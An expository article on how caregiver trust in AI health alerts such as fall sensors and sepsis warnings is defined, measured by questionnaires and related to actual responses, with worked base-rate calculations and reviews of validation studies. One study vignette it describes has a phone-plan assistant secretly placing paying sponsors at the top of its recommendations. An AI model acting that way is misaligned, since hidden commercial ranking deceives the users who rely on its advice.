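# Caregiver Trust in AI-Generated Alerts: How It Is Measured, How It Changes, and Whether It Predicts Response

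## What it means to trust an alert and to act on it

An AI alert in health care is a message that software sends to a person when a model's output suggests that a patient may need attention. In a hospital, the alert goes to a nurse or physician and often concerns deterioration. For example, a model scores the vital signs and laboratory results in the electronic record, and a high score prompts a warning that the patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In a care home, a camera system may notify the worker on duty that a resident has fallen. In a private house, motion sensors may send a message to a daughter because her father has not left his bedroom by ten in the morning. All of these people can be called caregivers, since each receives the alert and may act on it. According to *New Report Reveals Crisis Point for America's 63 million Family Caregivers*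 (2025), from AARP, the American association for older people, nearly one US adult in four is a family caregiver, 20 million more people than in 2015. Many of them have no AI system at home, but they would receive the alerts if they had one.

In most alert systems, a model turns data from sensors or records into a score, and software sends a message when the score passes a threshold. *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* (Kamo, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system in a Japanese care home for people with Parkinson's disease and related disorders. A ceiling camera measures distances with near-infrared light. A model inside the sensor locates 18 points on the resident's body, joins them into a skeleton and tracks its changes in posture. The system sends an alert when the movement meets the manufacturer's criteria for a fall.

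The threshold is the easiest part of this chain to change. How well a detector separates events from non-events depends on the technology, and users can do little about it, but anyone with access to the settings can move the threshold (Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*). Lowering it catches more real events but produces more false alarms. Designers typically set it low because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit alarms by Wickens and Colcombe (2007). The form of the message matters too. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, distinguish interruptive alerts, which break into a clinician's work in the record, from passive ones, such as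 icons and flags, which the clinician has to look for.

### Trust and dependence

The standard definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that combined research on trust between people with research on machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A night nurse who trusts a sepsis alert expects it to help catch infections early, but cannot be sure that it will, and the patient may suffer if it fails.

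Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the act of doing so. Lee and See called it an attitude instead, so as to keep trust separate from its effects. They borrowed a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether the operator uses it. A nurse in the middle of a resuscitation may ignore a sepsis alert that she trusts completely, and a son who has little trust in his mother's motion sensor may check on her after every alert because he lives across the street. Someone who defined trust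 as behaviour would wrongly call the nurse distrustful and the son trusting.

Dependence is the behaviour of letting the system's output guide what one does. Many papers, including Lee and See's, call this "reliance", but that word also has a narrower meaning. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the system raises an alert, from reliance in the narrow sense, which is refraining from precautions while the system is silent. A father who gets out of bed when his child's seizure alarm sounds is complying. If he also stays in bed on quiet nights instead of getting up to check, he is relying. Overriding an alert means dismissing it or doing something other than what it recommends.

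*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) explains the reasoning behind the distinction. Compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that correspond to a real event, and reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of silent periods in which nothing was wrong. A caregiver could therefore reasonably trust a system's silence much more than its alarms, or the other way round. Behaviour in the laboratory only partly matched this reasoning. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found that false alarms weakened both compliance and reliance, while misses appeared to weaken only reliance.

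*Trust in Automation*, Hoff and Bashir's (2015) review of 127 experiments, sorts the variation in people's trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is what a person brings to a system before using it; Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, list age and culture among its sources. Situational trust varies with the circumstances, and Pearson and colleagues (2016) tested two of these, workload and perceived risk. Learned trust comes from experience with the system or from what others report about it. A care worker may be wary of gadgets in general, more willing to rely on one during a short-staffed night shift, and less trusting of this one after a week of false alarms. A single question about "trust" would blend all three layers.

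The evidence that Lee and See collected doesn't clearly show that a trusting disposition makes people careless. In one experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, a hypothesis they think is worth testing.

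### Calibration

Researchers call that adjustment calibration, meaning the match between a person's trust and the system's actual capability. Overtrust is more trust than the system warrants, and Lee and See connect it with misuse. In their example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Undertrust, which they call distrust, is less trust than the system warrants. It leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

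A person can be well calibrated on average and still badly calibrated case by case. Suppose that one in five alerts from a fall sensor is true, and a care worker gives every alert a one-in-five chance. On average that is perfect. But if the alerts from the bathroom at night are mostly real and the ones from the armchair after lunch mostly aren't, the worker's trust is missing something. Lee and See's term for the missing quality is specificity, meaning that trust follows the capability of a particular function, or the system's capability at a particular moment. (Statisticians use the same word for the share of non-events in which a detector correctly stays silent, which has nothing to do with it.)

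Calibration also explains why more trust is not always better. Asan, Bayrak and Choudhury (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Trust in Healthcare*, observe that a clinician with maximum trust accepts every recommendation, including the wrong ones. They argue for a level of scepticism that suits the abilities of both the clinician and the system.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that this idea assumes someone can establish whether the output was correct, and that the decision's goals and options are already settled. The objection has little force for falls, since a video recording shows whether the person fell. It is stronger for predictions. If a nurse starts treatment after a sepsis alert and the patient stays well, the alert may have been false or the treatment may have worked, and nobody can tell which from that patient's record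 alone. The objection is stronger still for a message that an old man's morning looks "unusual", because it's unclear what would make the message correct.

### A fall sensor in numbers

A caregiver's trust in an alert can be low for good reason even when the detector is good. Take a sensor that monitors a person who falls on 1 day in 200. It detects 90% of falls, and it gives a false alert on 2% of the days without one. Over 1,000 days the expected counts are these:

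| | Day with a fall | Day without a fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 4.5 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| No alert | 0.5 | 975.1 | 975.6 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

Of 24.4 alerts, 4.5 are true. The same figure follows from Bayes's theorem, which combines the sensor's sensitivity (the share of real events that set off an alert), its false-alert rate and the base rate of falls:

PPV = (0.90 × 0.005) / (0.90 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.995) ≈ 0.18

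If falls occur on 5 days out of 1,000, a sensor with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-alert rate has a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 18%. It produces about 20 false alerts on the 995 days without a fall, compared with four or five correct alerts on the days with one. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) noted in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive warning systems often have low predictive values.

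One day in 200 is a realistic rate for a nursing home. *Robots in Nursing Homes* (2025) reports an average of 1.7 falls per resident per year, or one every 215 days. Hospital inpatients fall less often, at about 1.0 to 1.3 falls per 1,000 patient-days in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* (2026). At one fall per 1,000 patient-days, the same sensor would have a predictive value of about 4%.

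The care-home camera shows the base rate working in the other direction. Kamo and colleagues confirmed 74 falls among six residents in 6,272 hours of monitoring, which is a fall every three and a half days. The system detected 39 of them, a sensitivity of 52.7%, and its predictive value was 45.3%. Those figures imply some 47 false alerts, one every five or six days of monitoring, roughly nine times the rate of the imaginary sensor. Its alerts were nevertheless more than twice as likely to be true, because these residents fell so often. With the same detection and false-alert rates in the room of someone who falls on 1 day in 200, fewer than 2 alerts in 100 would be real. (After a software update the sensitivity rose to 67.6% and the predictive value was 41.8%, though with six residents neither figure is precise.)

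Laboratory accuracy is a poor guide to whether an alert at home can be trusted. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* (2026), a review, lists prototypes with 95% to 100% accuracy on simulated falls. In the test behind the 100% figure, seven participants performed 105 actions, of which 35 were staged falls. Falls make up a far smaller share of what people do at home.

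### When going is the right response

An 18% chance of being true sounds like a reason to stay put. Whether it is one depends on the stakes. Botzer and colleagues, following Meyer, compare the expected value of responding with that of not responding. Going to look is the better choice when

PPV × V(hit) + (1 − PPV) × V(false alarm) > PPV × V(miss) + (1 − PPV) × V(correct rejection)

where each V is the value of one outcome: finding a person who has fallen, walking over for nothing, leaving a fallen person on the floor, and rightly staying away. Collecting the terms gives a simpler rule. Respond when the chance that the alert is true, times the harm that going would avert, exceeds the chance that it is false, times the cost of a wasted visit.

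In the example, there are 19.9 false alerts for every 4.5 true ones, or about 4.4 to 1. Going is therefore right if missing a fall is more than about 4.4 times as bad as making a wasted visit. If a wasted visit takes five minutes of a care worker's time, the worker should go as long as finding a fallen resident promptly is worth more than 22 minutes of work, which hardly anyone would dispute.

The same calculation applies to days without an alert. The odds against a fall on such a day are about 1,950 to 1, so an extra check is worthwhile only if a missed fall is more than 1,950 times as bad as a needless visit, which is equivalent to losing about 160 hours of the worker's time. Between those two limits, the sensible policy is to comply with alerts and rely on their absence, even though more than four in five alerts are false.

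How much harm a response can avert depends on the alert. When a fall detector sends its message, the fall has already happened, and a visit can only shorten the time on the floor and bring treatment sooner. A sepsis alert may arrive early enough to prevent some of the damage, but only if the clinician hasn't already noticed the infection. A wasted visit has a greater downside when the nurse has to leave another patient to make it. Caregivers should also use any other information they have. The 18% applies to someone who knows only that the sensor went off, so a worker who left the resident asleep two minutes ago can reasonably put the chance lower.

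A caregiver can be right to respond to an alert without trusting the sensor, even if they expect the alert to be false and say so on a questionnaire. They can also be right not to respond to an alert that is probably true, if they have already dealt with the problem or if responding would prevent very little harm.

### Alert fatigue

The rule considers each alert in isolation. A relative using the sensor in the example would get a false alert about once in 50 days, which is bearable. A care worker responsible for 40 such residents would get about one alert every day, most of them false, on top of call bells and other alarms. Alert fatigue is the weaker or slower response that follows exposure to many alerts, especially false or irrelevant ones. Researchers agree on little beyond that. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025), a review that aimed to harmonise the definitions, found that many publications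 described the term only loosely or did not define it. The effects are easier to document. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that examined alerting, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects, including staff ignoring alarms or switching them off.

Fatigue also affects where a designer should set the alert threshold. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, model a forecaster who issues a warning whenever the probability of harm passes a threshold. If a fixed share of people comply, the best threshold equals the cost of protective action divided by the loss it prevents. If people comply less as false alarms mount, it follows from their formula that the best threshold is higher, because skipping some marginal warnings improves the response to the rest. A threshold that seems right for a single alert may therefore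 be too low over a year of alerts.

Alert fatigue is hard to infer from behaviour because an override log would record fatigue and a quick, competent judgement in the same way. Newton and colleagues interviewed 20 Australian junior doctors, who described several different experiences as fatigue. Some no longer noticed certain alerts, some recognised them by their colour or title and dismissed them unread, and others were exhausted by trying to work out what an alert meant. The doctors also found some alerts useful even though they overrode them within moments, because the alerts had made them consider the issue.

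Benk and Sokol note that researchers have used one measure, how often people follow the AI's output, as evidence of both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. A study that counted only visits made after an alert would treat a care worker who expects a false alarm but goes anyway the same as a daughter who goes because she believes every alert. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask what each expected to find.

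## Questionnaires that measure trust in AI

Researchers most often measure trust in an AI system by asking people how much they trust it. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published from January 2015 to October 2025 in which people and AI systems worked together on a health-care task. Only 57 of them measured trust. Of those, 41 used self-report, such as ratings of trust, confidence or willingness to use the system, and 19 used interviews or other qualitative methods. Researchers observed behaviour, such as overriding the AI, in 17 studies and measured calibration in 6. Some studies used more than one method.

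Strong and colleagues conclude that this literature can't establish how far stated trust departs from behaviour, or in which direction. In 88 of the 140 studies, the task was diagnosis, typically a clinician reading a scan with an AI system's help, which is quite different from a nurse responding to an alert that interrupts other work.

### The Trust in Automation Scale

The best-known questionnaire is the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, also called the Trust in Automated Systems Survey. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed it for the US Air Force Research Laboratory and described it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998). Earlier questionnaires reflected their designers' theories of trust, and Jian and colleagues wanted to start from what people understand by the word. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped them settle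 on a list of 96 words. Another 120 people at the university rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Thirty more then judged how similar the 30 most relevant words were, comparing them in 435 pairs. Only ten of those 30 people had automated systems in mind, while the others were thinking of trust between people or trust in general.

The 12 statements came from a cluster analysis, which groups words that people judge to be similar. "Sneaky", for example, became "The system behaves in an underhanded manner". The participants had rated words rather than machines, which helps explain why some of the statements fit machines badly, such as the one that requires a care worker to rate whether a fall sensor "has integrity". Loyalty and honour were among the five words that participants associated most closely with trust in automated systems.

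Respondents rate twelve statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five express distrust, such as that the system is deceptive, is underhanded or will do harm, or that the respondent is suspicious or wary of it. The other seven cover confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust and familiarity. Researchers reverse the scores on the first five, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and then average all twelve. Mixing the two kinds of statement limits the effect of people who agree with everything, since someone who circles 7 throughout scores 4.5 instead of 7.

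The HRI Scale Database, George Mason University's catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research, lists the scale as meeting 6 of 13 guidelines for scale development. Its expert reviewers found no definition of trust and no test of reliability or validity in the 2000 paper that first presented the scale in a journal. They also could not tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements or only the words they were based on.

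Another objection is that the scale makes trust look higher than it is. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found that ratings are skewed towards the positive end, and that at least 100 reports had used the scale unaltered. The order of the statements could contribute, since a respondent who has just rejected five negative statements in a row may feel committed to a favourable view. The wording could also inflate scores, regardless of order. Suppose a care worker thinks a fall sensor is honest but nearly useless. She gives it 1 for "deceptive", 1 for "underhanded", 2 for harm, 4 for suspicion and 5 for wariness. She gives 2 each for confidence, dependability, reliability and trust, 3 for security and 4 for integrity. She gives 7 for familiarity because she has worked with the sensor for years. Although she doesn't trust the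 sensor, her score is 4.1, just above the midpoint.

Researchers who try to repair the scale may also make its validation less applicable. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that altering parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine it. Evidence about the original wording and order may not carry over to the altered version.

### Reliability and validity

A scale has internal consistency if people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. When the items vary about equally, it is approximately

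α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Twelve items with an average correlation of 0.57 give an alpha of 0.94. Twelve items that correlate at only 0.3 still give 0.84, so a long questionnaire can reach a respectable alpha even if its items have fairly little in common.

Factor analysis looks for groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. An exploratory analysis identifies these groups from the data, while a confirmatory analysis tests whether a proposed grouping fits new data. Validity is the separate question of whether the scores reflect what the scale is supposed to measure. To assess it, researchers usually check whether scores change when they should, whether they correlate with related measures (convergent validity), and whether they predict an outcome that trust should influence (predictive or criterion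 validity).

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, ran these checks on the Trust in Automation Scale in two studies, each with 270 US adults recruited online. In the first, every participant read a short story about one of three systems: a self-driving car, an assistant that recommends phone plans, or an app that diagnoses illness. The system performed well in half of the stories and badly in the other half. The second study varied the system's integrity instead and replaced the medical app with a flight-booking app. In its low-integrity phone-plan story, the assistant put paying sponsors at the top of the list without saying so.

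Scores were higher when the systems performed well, as they should be. The diagnostic app averaged 4.66 when it performed well and 2.66 when it performed badly. Across the three systems, the gap between good and bad versions was 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations in the first study and about 1.5 to 2.5 in the second. These differences are very large, but the stories made it obvious whether a system had performed well. In one, the assistant had persuaded the reader to accept six months with poor reception and too little data. The studies don't show whether the scale would detect a much subtler difference, such as a caregiver's fall sensor giving a false alert on 4% of quiet days instead of 2%.

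Alpha was 0.94 in both studies. The exploratory analysis found two groups of items, roughly distrust and trust, with "I am wary of the system" belonging partly to each. In the second study, the fit was better when this item was grouped with the distrust items. That version scored 0.96 on one common fit index, where values above 0.95 count as good, but 0.09 on another, where values below 0.06 count as good.

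Jian and colleagues expected the statements to form one group, not two, because trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites in their word ratings, with correlations of about −0.95. A person may be able to hold both attitudes at once, as when a nurse values a sepsis alert and is also wary of it. But McGrath and colleagues can't rule out that the two groups appear only because people respond differently to negatively worded statements.

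The tests of convergent validity gave mixed results. A general tendency to trust other people was mostly unrelated to the scores. A tendency to trust machines was correlated with them, but in the first study only among people who had read about a system that worked well (correlations of 0.41 to 0.67). Among those who had read about a failure, the correlations were close to zero.

To test predictive validity, McGrath and colleagues asked participants whether they would follow the system's recommendation. Statistical models that combined the trust score with age, gender, education, disposition and the version of the story explained 70% to 88% of the variation in the answers, and the trust score was by far the strongest predictor. But no participant in either study actually followed or rejected a recommendation, and McGrath and colleagues call for tests against actual behaviour.

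### A short form for repeated use

Twelve questions are too many to answer after every alert, so researchers usually give the scale once, at the end of an experiment or a block of tasks. A single score can't show whether trust fell after the third false alarm or recovered after a correct one, so McGrath and colleagues created a three-item version. Respondents rate how confident they are in the system, how reliable they find it, and how much they can trust it, on the same scale from 1 to 7.

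They tested the short form in two further studies of 182 and 180 people, using the phone-plan stories. Half of each group answered the short form and half the full scale. The short form separated good systems from bad ones at least as well as the full scale. In the first of the two studies, the full scale averaged 3.45 for a poor performer and 5.05 for a good one, while the short form averaged 2.66 and 5.22. Scores can go lower on the short form, as they would for the imaginary care worker above, who would score 2 because her answers about deceit and familiarity no longer pull the average up.

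Alpha for the short form was 0.97, which for three items implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between them, so respondents were practically answering the same question three times. The form is useful for measuring trust quickly but less useful for finding out why trust has fallen. None of the items kept from the longer version mentions integrity, although scores on the short form did differ when the stories varied it. A family that trusts a bedroom camera to detect falls but suspects its maker of selling the footage would have no item on which to report that suspicion.

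McGrath and colleagues used four criteria to choose the three items, and one was how strongly an item correlated with the intention to follow the system. It is therefore unsurprising that the short form predicted intentions well, even in new samples. The case for using it repeatedly rests on its brevity. Each participant answered only once, so the four studies did not test whether the scores follow a person's trust over weeks of alerts.

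### Scales for health care

Several newer instruments are more closely tied to health care than the Trust in Automation Scale. They differ a good deal in who answered them and about what:

| Scale | Items | Respondents | What they rated | Compared with behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in Automation Scale | 12 (short form 3) | 540 US adults; 362 more in the short-form studies | A system in a short story | Not in its own validation |
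| TAIGHA | 10 (short form 4) | 385 UK adults | One piece of AI health advice | Yes, for 146 people |
| TrAAIT | 20 | 93 and then 73 clinicians | An AI tool they used at work | No |
| AI trust scale used with nurses | 8 | 550 nurses in China | AI | No |

TAIGHA (Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice) is the only one of the four whose developers compared its scores with a decision. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, argue that older scales mostly measure trustworthiness, meaning what people think of a system's qualities, rather than trust itself. A user of a medical chatbot has little basis for judging whether it is "underhanded", and may follow its advice without thinking it trustworthy. TAIGHA therefore concerns a single piece of advice. Five items express trust and five express distrust, and each set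 includes both beliefs and feelings. One trust item is "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", and one distrust item is about feeling tense when taking the advice into account.

The language model GPT-4.1 wrote 60 candidate items, and software removed the ones that overlapped or didn't group consistently. Ten experts then judged the remaining 28 for relevance, which left ten items, and 30 lay people checked these for clarity. For the main test, 385 UK adults each read one of 27 descriptions of a patient and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment in the next few days, and self-care. They then saw advice from another model, o3, chose again, and filled in the questionnaire. Alpha was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.93 for the distrust items. The short form keeps two trust items and two distrust items.

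For 146 people, the advice differed from their first choice, so they could either switch to it or keep that choice. The trust items in the full TAIGHA scale had a correlation of 0.35 with switching, and those in its four-item short form had the same correlation. The correlation was 0.24 for the Trust in Automation Scale and 0.07 for a questionnaire on people's general willingness to trust technology.

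Kopka and colleagues take the comparison as evidence that a questionnaire for a specific setting predicts behaviour better than a general one. That is plausible, but 146 people are too few to settle it. Williams's test, which compares two correlations from the same sample, gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the difference between 0.35 and 0.24 when applied to the published figures. Participants also rated their trust after deciding whether to switch, so some may have reported trust because they had just followed the advice. Switching counted as reliance whether or not the advice was good, so the result doesn't show whether people with higher scores followed good advice in particular or just followed more advice overall.

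TrAAIT is a questionnaire for clinicians that takes about five minutes and is designed to help hospitals find out why staff do or don't accept an AI tool. Its items cover the credibility of the tool's information, its value in clinicians' work and its reliability. Its developers created it with 93 physicians, nurses and other clinicians who used an AI-based communication app, and validated it at an urban cancer centre with 73 who used speech recognition to write notes. Trust explained 56% of the variation in acceptance, but acceptance meant only a stated willingness to adopt the tool. Neither tool raises alarms about patients. Clinicians who dislike a draft note can correct it when they have time, but a nurse who doubts a sepsis alert has to decide whether to leave what she is doing.

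*Human and AI Trust* (Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, 2025) introduces a 16-item scale for non-experts, developed around medical uses of AI. *Adapting a scale to assess clinicians' situational trust in AI*, a poster by Sloss, is more closely related to alerts. It describes a plan to adapt six items from research on self-driving vehicles for clinicians who use an AI early warning score.

### Two surveys of nurses

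High internal consistency can be misleading even when the respondents are the right people. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence*, gave an eight-item AI trust scale to 550 nurses at five Chinese hospitals. One item is "I would rely on AI without hesitation". The average score was 2.61 out of 5, and alpha was 0.944. The nurses also completed short scales on how uncertain they felt about AI and how competent they thought it was.

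The correlations that Liu and colleagues report between these three scales can't all be right, because no complete set of answers could produce them. Trust and perceived competence correlate at 0.77, uncertainty and perceived competence at 0.43, and trust and uncertainty at −0.31. The three would be compatible if the last figure were +0.31, and the study's regression also gives a positive link between uncertainty and trust, but Liu and colleagues treat the link as negative. If it was in fact positive, nurses who felt more uncertain about AI also reported more trust in it. One possible reason is that some nurses tended to agree with statements regardless of their content. That habit would also raise alpha if the statements in a scale were all worded in the same direction.

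Jin, Jian and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Measurement Misfit of a Generic Trust-in-Automation Scale*. They tested the Trust in Automation Scale on 712 nurses at eight hospitals in Shaanxi Province who received alerts from AI early warning systems as a mandatory part of their work. Alpha was −0.10 for the trust items and 0.08 for the distrust items. The negative alpha means that the trust items were, on average, slightly negatively related, so a nurse's answer to one was no use in predicting her answer to another.

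Most answers to the trust items were bunched near the top of the scale, which could have lowered alpha by leaving little variation for the items to share. Nurses who must use a system may see no point in criticising it on a form. The scale reached an alpha of 0.94 elsewhere, so this survey shows that an alpha found with one group of respondents in one setting may not hold in another. The survey alone doesn't show that the scale fails with every kind of alert, because the low alpha could also come from translation or hurried answering.

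Jin and colleagues also sorted the nurses into four groups by how they described their interaction with the system, and found no difference in trust scores between the groups. Their models for predicting the answer to a single overall question about trust did worse on new data than guessing the average for everyone.

### From a trust score to an action

The Trust in Automation Scale shows the contrast between intention and behaviour most clearly, because researchers have compared it with both. McGrath and colleagues found that single items from the scale correlated with the intention to follow a system at up to 0.92. In the study by Kopka and colleagues, the whole scale correlated with actual switching at 0.24, which means it accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching.

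Part of this gap comes from how the studies were designed. McGrath and colleagues pooled people who had read about excellent systems with people who had read about terrible ones, which inflates any correlation. Kopka and colleagues recorded a yes-or-no choice, and even a score that predicts such a choice perfectly can't normally have a correlation of 1 with it. If half the people switch and the scores follow a bell curve, the highest possible correlation is about 0.8.

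Poor reliability explains almost none of why the correlation is as low as 0.24. Random error in a questionnaire multiplies its correlations by the square root of its reliability, which is 0.97 for an alpha of 0.94. A perfectly reliable version would therefore raise the correlation only to about 0.25.

A single decision about one patient is a noisier measure than the questionnaire, because it depends on the symptoms, the advice and how sure the person was beforehand. Recording the same person's responses to 50 alerts would measure their general tendency much better, and trust might predict that tendency better than it predicts a single decision. Trust might also predict nothing, if the situation determines the response. Where care workers have to check every fall alert, a worker with a trust score of 2 and a colleague with a score of 6 both go every time, so trust scores cannot predict their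 responses however good the questionnaire is.

A general score also hides how trust varies with the patient's condition. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of 57 clinicians, 75% said they trusted AI for stable ward patients, but only 47% did for deteriorating ward patients and 44% for the critically ill. Alerts mostly concern the last two groups, so a question about AI in general would probably overstate how much clinicians trust it when an alert arrives.

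Some questionnaires include the respondent's own likelihood of acting among the trust items, which can make trust appear to predict the intention to act when it does not. Suppose nurses rate how much they trust an alert, how reliable they think it is, and how likely they are to act on it, and the three ratings are combined into one trust score. If the first two ratings correlate with each other at 0.6 and neither correlates with the third, the score will still correlate with the third at about 0.49, because the score includes it. If the score also predicted real responses, the third rating alone might account for the prediction.

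Milder versions of this problem are common. The statement "I would rely on AI without hesitation" is closer to a prediction of one's own behaviour than to an attitude. Kopka and colleagues had their language model write items based on a definition of trust as willingness to follow the advice, although most of the resulting items concern beliefs and feelings. The outcome measure can also be flawed. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a Romanian study, concerns the overrides nurses say they intend, which may differ from those they make. To test whether trust leads to action, researchers have to measure the two separately, preferably trust first.

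None of these scales can show on its own whether a caregiver's trust is calibrated to a system's accuracy. If 18% of a fall sensor's alerts are true, a trust score of 4.5 out of 7 can't be judged too high or too low, because the two numbers are in different units. To calculate the gap, a researcher would have to ask the caregiver what share of alerts she expects to be true and compare her answer with the sensor's record.

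Researchers do not appear to have validated any trust scale with family carers who receive alerts. TAIGHA comes closest because its respondents were lay people making health decisions, but they read one piece of advice about a patient they knew only from a written description. A daughter with a sensor in her father's house gets alerts she didn't ask for, month after month, and she knows far more about him than the system records. She also has to decide whether he is safe when no alert comes. The Trust in Automation Scale has no item that separates these two kinds of trust, so if she believes every alert but still worries when there isn't one, she has to give a single rating for both.

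## Laboratory experiments with imperfect alarms

In a laboratory, researchers decide how often an alarm is wrong and record every response to it. They can then compare each person's trust rating with the system's accuracy and with that person's behaviour over many alarms. However, few of these experiments involve patients. Participants usually drive, screen baggage or fly a simulated aircraft, and many are students.

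### How closely trust and dependence are related

Some researchers measure trust by dependence, assuming that people who follow a system trust it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, tested this assumption by reviewing published correlations between the two. The average correlation across people was low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more.

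*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) gives the figures from an earlier version of the review. That version covered 14 articles in which researchers measured trust by questionnaire and dependence by behavior. The weighted average correlation was 0.15 (standard deviation 0.27), and individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. At 0.15, trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in dependence. If both follow a bell curve, a person with above-average trust has about a 55% chance of above-average dependence, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

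Small samples explain part of the spread. The highest correlation comes from an experiment by Muir and Moray with only six people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.24 and 0.97.

The review provides little evidence that trust predicts a person's response rate over many alarms better than it predicts a single decision. Its average is lower than the 0.24 that Kopka and colleagues found for one decision about health advice, but the tasks and questionnaires differ too much for a strict comparison.

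Patton lists each correlation with its sample size and the kind of behaviour involved, so it is possible to average them separately:

| Behaviour | Correlations | Range | Average, weighted by sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance (agreeing with an alert) | 10 | −0.22 to 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Narrow reliance (agreeing with silence) | 9 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Use (switching the automation on) | 6 | −0.23 to 0.71 | 0.04 |

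The average correlation for compliance depends heavily on one paper, by Chien and colleagues (2020), which supplied half of the correlations and most of the participants. Without that paper, the average is about zero.

Trust was also more closely related to reliance than to compliance in the experiments that measured both. Davenport and Bustamante (2010) tested 100 people and found that trust had a correlation of 0.17 with reliance and −0.06 with compliance. Huegli and colleagues (2022) found three positive correlations with reliance, from 0.13 to 0.20, and three negative ones with compliance, from −0.03 to −0.22. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) reported a correlation of 0.31 for reliance but gave no figure for compliance because that correlation wasn't significant, which Patton thinks may have skewed the average. Each of these differences is small enough to be due to chance, but they are all in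 the same direction.

A possible reason is that an alert prompts people to check whatever they think of the system, while nothing prompts them to check when it is silent. If that holds at home, a daughter's trust in her father's fall sensor would be a weak predictor of whether she visits after an alert, and a somewhat better predictor of whether she still phones him on evenings without one.

People's use of automation also depends on their confidence in themselves. In Patton's first experiment, participants managed a simulated warehouse while doing a second task. They used the automation more when their trust in it was high and their confidence in their own ability was low. In later experiments, participants had to identify hostile ships, and how difficult they found the task also affected how much they used the automation. A nurse with 20 years' experience may trust a sepsis alert as much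 as a new colleague does but follow it less because she has more confidence in her own examination. A questionnaire that measures only trust in the alert would not detect this difference in self-confidence.

Patton suggests that monitoring (how much people look at the automation) may be a better behavioural sign of trust than following its advice. People who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. But the average comes from only three correlations, two of them from the same 35 people and the third from six people. Patton left out a fourth correlation, of +0.35, because people in that study had to seek out extra information instead of glancing at a display. The distinction matters for caregivers, who can look at a sensor's app in a second but may have to drive for an hour to reach a parent's house.

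### Differences between people and changes within one person

The second main finding in the published review comes from experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Patton and Wickens report that higher reliability raised both trust ratings and dependence, but raised trust ratings twice as fast. This is compatible with the low correlation because the correlation compares people with one another, while these experiments compare behaviour under better and worse automation.

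Suppose one nurse rates her trust in an alert at 6 out of 7 and responds to 60% of alerts, while her colleague rates his at 3 and responds to 80%. When false alerts become more common, her trust falls to 4 and her response rate to 50%, while his trust falls to 1 and his response rate to 70%. Trust and response fall together for each of them, but at both times the nurse with more trust responds less, perhaps because she has sicker patients to look after.

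A ward manager who wants to know which nurses are likely to miss alerts needs a correlation across people, and the evidence suggests that trust scores would be nearly useless for this. Trust ratings are more informative about changes within people, which is what a software team needs to predict the effect of an upgrade. They usually show the direction of the change but are likely to exaggerate its size. If the ratio of two holds, a 20-point rise in trust on a 100-point scale would accompany a rise of about 10 percentage points in the response rate.

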